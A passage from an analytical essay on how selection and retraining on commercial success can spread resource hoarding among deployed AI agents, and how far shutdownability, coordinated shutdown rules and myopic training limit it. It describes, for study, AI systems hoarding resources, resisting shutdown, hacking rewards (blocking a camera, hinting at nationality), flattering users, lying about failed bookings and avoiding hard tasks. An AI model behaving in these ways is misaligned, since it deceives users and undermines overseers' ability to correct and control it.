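The assessor must also decide what counts as a descendant. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model on an old one's outputs) and next-generation training as reproduction, so retraining can be a form of selection too. If a new agent takes its prompt from one predecessor and its scripts from another, the assessor can trace each separately.

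Public records give some information about which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among about two million models on Hugging Face. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used a similar dataset to study the spread of models that handle both images and text, but about 60% of those models had no recorded parent. Such records also do not show what resources a deployed copy uses or controls, so an assessor will mostly depend on the firm's own logs.

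### Estimating the advantage

With two variants, the assessor can plot the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's resources to A's. If B's advantage is constant, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the advantage per cycle, 0.0465 in the example.

Epidemiologists use the same method on virus variants, counting genetic sequences instead of resources. In *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, Valaška and Boďová (2026) estimated a slope of 0.107 per day when Covid-19's Delta variant replaced Alpha in the UK, and 0.237 when Omicron replaced Delta. Dividing 4.4 by the slope gives the time a variant's share takes to rise from 10% to 90%, which is about 41 days for Delta and 19 for Omicron. They fitted the line only where the new variant's share was between 5% and 95%, to reduce distortion at the extremes.

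With more than two variants, comparing each one with the same reference variant works best. If each is instead compared with all the others combined, changes among the others can make a constant advantage appear to vary (*The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal & Duotang*, 2024). A procurement firm could use its most common ordinary prompt as the reference. If the trait is a quantity, such as spare machines per order, the assessor can instead regress fitness on it across all the agents, as in the four-agent example.

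A delay in the records can give a straight line the wrong slope. Suppose A and B grow at the same rate, which falls by one percentage point each quarter as the firm's expansion slows. The firm logs A's resources immediately but B's a quarter late, because reserved machines appear only on the next invoice. It is then always comparing B's growth last quarter with A's growth this quarter, so B seems to have a steady advantage of about one point. Valaška and Boďová found this kind of bias in simulated epidemics, even where the line fitted well. Delays do not change the slope if both growth rates are constant, but the assessor should check the dates on the records before trusting it.

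Average growth rates can mislead when growth is volatile, because growth compounds. If a variant's resources double in good cycles and shrink by 60% in equally common bad ones, its average growth rate is 20%, but one cycle of each leaves it with only 80% of what it had. The assessor should average the logarithms of the growth factors instead. Blume and Easley make a similar point about investors who earn higher expected returns by taking extra risks but still lose their share of the market.

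### Common errors

If orders double, both variants may double their holdings. The computing bill rises, but B's share does not change, so selection has not contributed to the increase. The population may still be accumulating resources, but a limit on copying B would not slow that.

An assessor can also easily mistake the effect of capability for an effect of hoarding. Suppose that half the agents are capable and leave 1.2 copies each, while the rest leave 0.8, and that hoarding makes no difference to either figure. If three-quarters of the capable agents hoard but only a quarter of the others do, hoarders leave 1.1 copies on average and non-hoarders 0.9. Hoarding then rises from 50% of the population to 55% in one cycle. This is selection under the Price equation, but not under the stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, because hoarding did not cause the extra copies. The assessor can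 detect the difference by comparing hoarders with non-hoarders of equal ability. The firm could then stop hoarding from spreading this way by copying the capable agents that don't hoard.

Pilgrim and colleagues found such a link in their arithmetic markets, where accuracy and the number of tokens written had a correlation of 0.82 across 1,751 agents. In the market that fined errors, tokens per task rose from 312 to 443, although the market put no price on tokens. This increase could reflect selection for accuracy, but tokens also rose to 383 in the control condition, where agents were removed at random, and the final difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. As with accuracy, part of the rise may come from rewording, and that part would belong in the inheritance term.

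Several hundred agents may descend from very few founders, so counting each agent separately can greatly overstate the evidence. In the same control condition, each of the twenty founding agents made up 5% of the population. After 25 rounds, the largest lineage made up 32% on average, through luck alone, and any of its habits would have spread with it. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run as one observation, but a firm has only one run unless its divisions copy their agents separately.

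An assessor can measure how concentrated the lineages are by squaring each lineage's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If one lineage has half the agents and five others have a tenth each, the result is 3.3, so the fleet is about as diverse as one with three equal lineages. Cebrian applied this measure to the parents of vision-language models and found heavy concentration. Among fine-tuned models whose parents could also handle images, 28% came from a single parent and 49% from three.

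Chance also matters most when a variant is rare. *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities* (2025) estimates that luck outweighs selection until a variant's share reaches about 1/(N × s), where N is the effective population size and s is the variant's advantage. The effective size is smaller than the actual number of agents if only a few of them leave copies. With an effective size of 400 and B's advantage of 0.0465, the threshold is about 5%. A variant that starts as 1% of the fleet, or four agents, could easily die out, so the figure of 99 cycles assumes that it survives.

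A long run of success can still be luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days at one toss per second, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. To check whether a trend could be due to chance, the assessor can simulate many fleets in which managers copy at random and count how often the simulated trend is at least as steep as the real one. *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes Approximation for Inference Under a Wright-Fisher Model* (2023) uses similar simulations to judge estimates of selection.

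A simulation like this can miss other explanations. Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe*, studied a virus variant that spread from Spain in the summer of 2020 and reached 15% to 80% of sequences in many countries. They found no evidence that it was more transmissible. Holidaymakers had carried it home hundreds of times, and its rise slowed or stopped in most countries once summer travel ended. Their travel model reproduced the shape of the rise but underestimated the final share, by up to 11-fold in some countries, probably in large part because it undercounted infected travellers. Likewise, if a firm fills new offices with agents from one division, that division's habits will become more common across the firm even if they give no advantage. A real advantage should keep raising the habits' share within each office after it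 opens.

### When selection works against accumulation

The advantage passes to A if B's growth falls below A's 5%. That could happen if the firm charged agents for idle machines, or if B's habits annoyed customers. Losing about 4.5% of its business each cycle would cancel B's advantage, since 1.10 × 0.955 is about 1.05. Human choices about which systems to keep can also reverse the advantage, as in Lo and Zhao's growth model.

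The advantage may also change as B spreads. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model of competing firms, prices shift as some firms gain capital, and this changes which firms are most profitable. A supplier might give quicker quotes to a few agents with open accounts, but it would have no reason to favour any of them if every agent kept an account open. The advantage could instead grow if hoarding makes computing time scarce, because agents without reserves might then do worse than before.

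Imperfect copying can limit B's share of the population even if its advantage persists. If rewording removes the habit from 2% of B's copies each cycle, turning them into A, B's share levels off at about 56%. If it removes the habit from more than 4.5%, B dies out.

Even if selection turns against accumulation, it may be too weak to matter. Suppose a charge for idle machines takes 6% of B's resources per cycle and none of A's. B now grows by 4% per cycle and A by 5%, so selection works against B. But B would take 480 cycles to fall from half the population to 1%, which is 120 years at quarterly cycles. A charge of 10% would cut this to 94 cycles, about as long as B took to spread.

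## Testing whether shutdownability limits the population

A firm that finds hoarding on the rise could switch off the hoarding agents in an afternoon if they are shutdownable, whereas a charge on idle machines would take 94 cycles to reverse the trend. Shutdownability therefore seems like a strong answer to the selection argument, though its effect depends on who uses the switch and on which agents.

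### What shutdownability promises

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong brought the term "corrigible" into AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They used it broadly, for an agent that accepts correction, does not deceive the people in charge, repairs safety measures that break, and preserves these properties in any system it creates. They also studied a simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts to maximise a utility function U, which gives each possible outcome a score. The designers try to build U out of a function for normal work, U_N, and a function for shutting down, U_S. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) list the conditions that U should meet:

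1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. Any new agents that it creates are corrigible too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues showed how hard it is to meet all five conditions, and the one about successors has been especially hard. One approach, *utility indifference*, gives an agent that shuts down the reward it would otherwise have expected. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a naive version fails because it sets this compensation only when the agent reaches a point where someone could press the shutdown button. The agent may still get more reward by avoiding that point, or by turning itself into an agent with no button.

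*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a method that handles successors better. The agent scores each plan twice, once on how well it does its work if the human lets it continue and once on whether it stops if the human tells it to. It treats the instruction as fixed in both cases, so it gains nothing by influencing the instruction. It also does not create subagents that would not obey. The proof relies on further assumptions, including that the human will know enough to ask for shutdown when it is needed.

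The condition about successors applies only to agents created by other agents, but at the procurement firm the managers make the copies. The firm could extend the condition to copies made by anyone, but this would require the copies to obey shutdown without limiting the resources they hold. The fifth condition even gives agents a reason to hoard wherever hoarding helps with their normal work.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the narrower problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button and do not try to prevent or cause the press (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such a procurement agent would prefer a hundred days of punctual deliveries to a hundred days of late ones, but would not prefer either of these to a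 fifty-day run that ends in shutdown, or the reverse. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Blocking the button would only make longer runs more likely, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to block it.

Thornley and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025). They trained simple agents to move around a grid and reduced an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose runs of the same length. The agents learned to choose run lengths at random and still pursued their goals effectively at each length.

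An agent like this can still prefer holding more machines to holding fewer in a run of the same length. Because it ignores how likely an early shutdown is, a higher risk of shutdown would not lead it to hold fewer.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes a looser standard, which applies only in specified circumstances and covers any request to shut down. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent might reasonably encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to a catastrophe. Allowing this would not help much here, because no single procurement agent's actions would lead to one.

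Company rules set similar requirements in plainer language. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), adds that they may not evade shutdown or expand their own task goals. Microsoft plans to use the code in training after six weeks of public comment. The ban on expanding goals comes closest to a limit on acquisition, but a procurement agent can reserve too many machines for its current order without expanding its goal.

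### Who would press the switch?

An assessor also has to ask who would decide to stop an agent, on what evidence, and at what cost to themselves.

At the procurement firm, each manager can switch off the agents in one team. In the team's logs, the manager sees agents that fill their orders cheaply and stay within their limits, so the manager has no reason to stop them. Accumulation shows up in the firm's totals, such as machines held per order. The finance director sees those totals but does not know which agents are responsible. A safety team could combine the logs and the totals, but it may have no authority to stop a profitable agent.

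Carey and Everitt's standard covers part of this. It requires the agent to obey shutdown requests, to keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would help, and to ensure that shutting down does no harm. But a procurement agent can only report what it knows, which does not include what the rest of the fleet holds. Every agent could tell its own manager everything it knows without anyone learning that hoarding was spreading.

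An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion when nobody shuts it down. As *Corrigibility Transformation* explains, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is, because the human's decision to press the switch gives it information about what they want. By the same logic, such an agent could take a manager's silence as approval of its open accounts, even if the manager had never looked at them.

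Pressing the shutdown button mostly hurts the manager, who will probably miss the quarter's target without the team's best agents, while the whole firm benefits from a smaller computing bill. Shutdown also becomes more disruptive as the agents accumulate resources. If agents handle 10% of the firm's orders, staff could probably cover for them for a week. If agents handle 80% and the staff who used to place orders have left, a week without them could stop production.

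Switching off an agent also does not release the resources it holds, so operators would have to close its accounts and cancel its reservations.

### Shutdown decisions are selection too

Firms already switch agents off for ordinary reasons, mostly because they perform badly. Suppose a firm has 1,000 frugal agents, which hold one spare machine each, and 1,000 hoarding agents, which hold three each and earn more as a result. All of them stop when told. In each cycle, operators switch off 20% of the frugal agents and 5% of the hoarding ones, simply because the frugal ones are less profitable. After ten cycles, the numbers left are:

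Frugal: 1,000 × 0.80^10 ≈ 107

Hoarding: 1,000 × 0.95^10 ≈ 599

Hoarding agents now make up about 85% of the survivors, although no agent resisted shutdown and nobody made any copies. Each cycle multiplied the ratio of hoarding to frugal agents by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. At that rate, a hoarding variant that started at 1% of the population would reach half in 27 cycles.

The fleet's spare machines fall from 4,000 to about 1,900 over the ten cycles because the fleet has shrunk by almost two-thirds. But most firms would replace the agents they withdraw. If this firm copies the survivors until it has 2,000 agents again, about 1,696 of them will be hoarders, and the fleet will hold about 5,390 spare machines, 35% more than it started with.

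Making the agents more shutdownable would not change any of these figures, since every agent already stops when told. The figures would change if a safety team also switched off agents for hoarding. The team could keep the two variants level by removing about 16% of the remaining hoarding agents each cycle, since 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.80. In the first cycle, it would have to stop 150 of the firm's best earners. If the team caught only half of the hoarders it reviewed, it would have to review almost a third of that variant every cycle.

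### When rivals take over the work

Switching off all of one firm's agents may not reduce accumulation across its industry. Suppose three procurement companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agents that handle a combined 100 orders a day. Alder handles 40 and holds two machines per daily order. Birch and Cedar handle the other 60 and hold three machines per daily order. The three companies hold (40 × 2) + (60 × 3) = 260 machines in total.

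Alder becomes worried about its agents and switches them all off. The total rises to 300 if its customers all go to Birch and Cedar, which keep holding three machines per order, and falls to 180 if the customers all wait for human buyers instead. The total falls only if more than a third of Alder's orders don't go to its rivals. Birch and Cedar might rent the machines that Alder gives up.

If Alder held three machines per order and its rivals held two, its withdrawal would instead reduce the total from 240 to 200, even if every customer moved to a rival. But a company that is willing to stop its own agents has probably restrained them already, so its competitors may replace its agents with more acquisitive ones.

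### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o show how users can influence whether a company keeps a system running. GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models, including GPT-4o, from its consumer apps. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that the loss of GPT-4o was users' biggest complaint about the launch.

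OpenAI changed course the next day. Willison quotes a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that Plus subscribers got GPT-4o back over the weekend. The following week, OpenAI made it a default option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

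That notice came on 29 January 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that it did. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It was retiring the model now because it had improved newer ones in these respects and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among the paying subscribers who could choose it.

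The case shows that a system can stay in use because people are attached to it. OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time, but kept it for another six months because people wanted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing, but OpenAI's account contains no sign that it sought money, computing power or access, or that it resisted withdrawal.

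Later models also kept some of what users liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI said user feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer more control over warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that GPTs, the custom assistants people build in ChatGPT, would move automatically to the closest newer model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. When a company says it has retired a system, an assessor should therefore check which products still use it and what its successors have kept.

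By February 2026, OpenAI could retire GPT-4o relatively easily because most people had stopped using it. A company would find it much harder to switch off systems that had taken over a large share of its work.

### What shutdownability does prevent

Shutdownability still matters. If a firm discovers after ten cycles that most of its agents hoard resources, it can replace them all, provided they stop when told.

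Shutdownability also prevents selection for resistance to shutdown. Suppose that some frugal agents learned to evade half of the shutdowns aimed at them, so that they lost 10% of their number each cycle while other frugal agents lost 20%. After ten cycles, their number relative to the others would have more than tripled, solely because they resisted shutdown. If every agent stops when told, none can gain this advantage.

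Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that unfinished tasks can make some leading language models resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory (the record of an agent's steps through a task) into a shutdown test. An assessor should want every agent to pass such tests, and should then check which agents the firm actually shuts down.

### A coordinated shutdown rule

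Operators could limit the population by tying shutdown to total holdings. For example, they might agree to switch off agents whenever AI systems together hold more than a set amount of computing power, until the total falls below it. That would make premise 4 of the selection argument false, because people would be offsetting the advantage of the agents that acquire more.

Which agents they switch off matters a great deal. The firm with frugal and hoarding agents ended up with 5,390 spare machines after it refilled its fleet. If its limit were 4,000, it could comply by switching off 26% of each variant, but hoarders would still make up 85% of the fleet, and the total would exceed the limit again as soon as the firm replaced the agents it had switched off. If it instead replaced 696 hoarding agents with frugal ones, it would have 1,000 of each again and hold 4,000 spare machines, without losing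 any capacity to fill orders.

A rule like this needs four things, and an assessor can look for signs that any of them is missing:

| Condition | What it requires | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone can order shutdowns across teams or firms, including of profitable agents | The safety team can only advise, and each manager decides alone |
| Shared triggers | Operators agree in advance on what to count and when to act | Firms count different resources, or debate the limit after passing it |
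| Coverage | The rule includes rivals and agents that run on outside suppliers' systems | Work or machines move to operators that the rule does not cover |
| Willingness | Operators comply even when it costs them money | Operators keep granting exceptions or raise the limit as holdings approach it |

The rule also has to specify which firms' agents are shut down. If five firms share every cut equally, a firm that adds 100 machines beyond the limit gives up only 20 of them, so each firm has an incentive to keep growing. Requiring the first cuts to come from the firms with the most machines per order would weaken that incentive.

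Microsoft's draft code would make such a rule easier to carry out, because Microsoft's models would comply with shutdown orders. But the code covers only the company's own models, and the provisions that BNN Bloomberg and Huxiu describe concern how each model behaves, not what all the copies hold in total. BNN Bloomberg reports that after the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a "warning shot" and said it was time for the labs to coordinate. Huxiu reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could supply the figures for a shared trigger, but only if they counted copies and holdings as well as testing models.

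There is some evidence that developers would be willing to restrain their systems. Microsoft told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Suleyman said that the company would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", and called this a "novel position in the industry". But his pledge applies to a system that looks dangerous, and a fleet of obedient procurement agents may never include one. A shutdown trigger based on the agents' total holdings avoids this problem because it doesn't require showing that any particular agent is dangerous.

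Pledges are also easy to make until someone has to act on them. An assessor could learn more from a drill in which the firm instructs its managers to switch off a profitable group of agents for a day and records who complies, who asks for an exception, and where customers' orders go in the meantime.

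## Testing whether myopic training survives retraining on commercial success

Myopic training should prevent accumulation by giving agents no learned reason to stock up for later orders, whereas switching agents off deals with accumulation after it has happened. The procurement agents had this training, but hoarding spread anyway because the firm copied whichever agents did best over a whole quarter. An assessor therefore has to compare the time horizon used in training with the one used to decide which agents the firm copies or learns from.

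### Three kinds of short-sighted training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary training values an action by adding up the rewards that follow it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can pay $5 to open a supplier account that will save $10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, opening the account is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = $4. If developers set γ to zero, only the $5 cost counts, so training discourages opening the account.

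Developers can instead count rewards in full up to a cut-off, such as the end of an order, and ignore everything after it. The procurement firm trained its agents this way. They could learn to plan within an order, but nothing that happened afterwards affected their rewards. If leaving an account open made no difference to the reward for an order, training neither encouraged nor discouraged the habit.

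A third method rewards each step according to a supervisor's approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a version called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In MONA, the agent trains only on the reward for its current step, but that reward includes the supervisor's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor.

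"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. Code from the MONA-trained model scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on tests it had not written.

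In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's performance.

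The last setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected this, but an agent could block the camera with one box and score twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, while the fully myopic agent did not.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as sycophancy, where telling users what they want to hear can earn a reward immediately. MONA also works only if approval does not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decision a frozen model then made, nationality began to affect decisions again.

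Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest method relies on the supervisor's own plan for finishing the task, and the least safe rewards the real result, which amounts to ordinary training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, treats the methods in between as an open problem. A firm that retrains its agents on revenue is at the least safe end, even if every training run is myopic.

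### How a firm adds a longer horizon

Retraining on commercial success creates an outer loop with four steps:

1. The firm deploys several variants.
2. It records how much revenue each one earns, or how many customers return.
3. It keeps the best performers.
4. It trains their successors on transcripts of what they did.

The procurement firm scored each order separately during training, so an agent's decision to leave a supplier account open got no credit for the money it saved on later orders. The quarterly total includes those savings, so the firm keeps the agents that leave accounts open and trains successors to imitate them.

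The imitation can be completely myopic. A successor trained only to predict the next piece of text in a transcript, with no reward for later orders, will still learn a habit that took a quarter to pay off. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* treats the updates within one training run as a model's development, and the choice among finished models as selection. In these terms, myopic training limits development but not selection.

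### Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's experiment

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiment on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by making its readers more predictable. They designed two very simple "unit tests" in which a learner can do better later by accepting a worse result now. A learner that does so fails.

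In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting slightly over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but lets the learner predict the first number with less error at the next step.

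The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Since the researchers set the discount factor γ to zero, the agent should defect. Cooperating is a form of investment, like leaving a supplier account open, so an agent that cooperates has failed to be myopic.

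The outer loop was *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. After a set interval, it ranked them by their results on the interval's last step. It then replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including what they had learned, and randomly varied settings such as learning speed. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same.

Learners trained alone almost always passed both tests, but those in large populations under the outer loop often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations failed more because they were more likely to include an unusual learner that cooperated and did well, which the outer loop could copy. Shorter intervals also caused more failures because the outer loop could copy more often. A firm that ranks thousands of agents every week has both risk factors.

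Agents learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop compared only one reward per agent. The likely reason is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so its current reward includes the benefit of its earlier move. If everyone else cooperates and earns 0, an agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 after that, which puts it among the worst performers. Similarly, a firm could not solve the problem just by ranking its agents after every order, because an agent's score on today's order may depend on accounts it opened last month.

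With a different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over each interval, the agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to cause the problem, but it is not the only cause.

A discount factor of zero did not guarantee myopia even without an outer loop. When Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so its estimate for cooperating came mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, which give higher rewards. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting state and one invented memory, but it shows why an assessor should test for myopia rather than rely on the training settings alone.

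### The recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in that type, and users who saw articles they liked became more likely to return. They trained the recommender only to predict clicks. They ran twenty recommenders with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

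The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the user base change faster and users' interests change faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the outer loop was associated with more change above about 60% accuracy and less change below it. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change, so the relevant finding is that selecting for accuracy increased it, even though no one rewarded the recommenders for changing their users.

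The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that invests in one environment leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so investing no longer improves its rank. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

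Context swapping did not work in the recommender. The rate and extent of change stayed about the same under the outer loop, and recommenders trained without the outer loop learned less well. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the simulated audiences had diverged, so what worked with one no longer worked with another.

The procurement firm could try something similar by moving agents between sets of supplier accounts after every order. It would have to mix agents from different lineages, because rotating accounts within a single lineage would keep the benefits in that lineage. Rotation might also fail if suppliers differ so much that agents need to know them well.

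All these learners were tiny. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number, which set how likely it was to defect. The experiment shows that selection can undo myopic training, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in large models.

### Outer loops for language models

Developers can now use the same kind of outer loop on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a model at a time on puzzles, reasoning problems or tasks that involved using software. A copy in the bottom quarter that was far enough behind the best took on the weights of a stronger one. On all four benchmarks, these populations scored higher on average than eight copies trained separately with the same computing power.

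Their experiments measured accuracy and task completion, not whether models invested in later rounds. They also selected models using a fixed set of problems, which a model could not make easier through its earlier actions. A company that used the same method but selected by revenue would lose that protection, because an agent's past actions can affect what it earns now.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

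On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

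OpenAI had also A/B tested the update with a small group of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user response. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and later called the launch "the wrong call".

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that the training signal was, if anything, too myopic. But OpenAI may have used a longer horizon to choose between versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), found that OpenAI overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's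 *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the company's key measures of success.

A user's return the next day falls outside any single conversation, so selecting for it can favour habits that rewarding each conversation separately would not. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mentions ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns but does not say how much return rates counted. The update made the model more agreeable rather than more inclined to acquire resources, and OpenAI reversed it within days. However, users' attachment to GPT-4o later helped to keep the model in service.

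### Repeated training on feedback and sales

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained language models on simulated users' ratings of conversations that lasted only one or two turns. Within a few rounds, a safety-trained model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while treating nearly everyone else normally.

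The short horizon did not prevent any of this, because flattery and lies were rewarded within the same conversation. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons made manipulation worse.

The researchers tried to clean up the training data, which is relevant to any firm that trains on transcripts. They had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the retrained model stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking at all. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on public safety tests, so an assessor who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

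Competition for customers can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. For each product, candidate or news story, the audience chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winning message and the reasoning behind it. This closely matches steps 3 and 4 of the outer loop, except that it selects messages rather than whole agents.

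Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was the other model's share, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. People also preferred the trained sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the commercial gain was not limited to simulated customers.

But harm did not rise in proportion to success. In one case, misleading claims in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% while the model's win rate barely changed, so training on winners can evidently spread a trait that did little to help them win. The paper's abstract also reports a 6.3% sales gain alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though these figures come from two different training methods.

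Some companies already retrain models on data from live users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of the model's work in their code and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures, and noticed the second because the model was editing less and less. A procurement firm that trained successors only on completed orders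 could similarly end up with agents that abandon difficult orders.

Cursor's process mostly adjusts a single line of models rather than choosing among many. Its horizon may soon get longer, though. Users now usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects agents to work for several hours and receive feedback on the finished result. Jackson and colleagues think, plausibly, that this feedback will be clearer, but it would also depend more on outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues consider less safe.

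### A worked example of retraining

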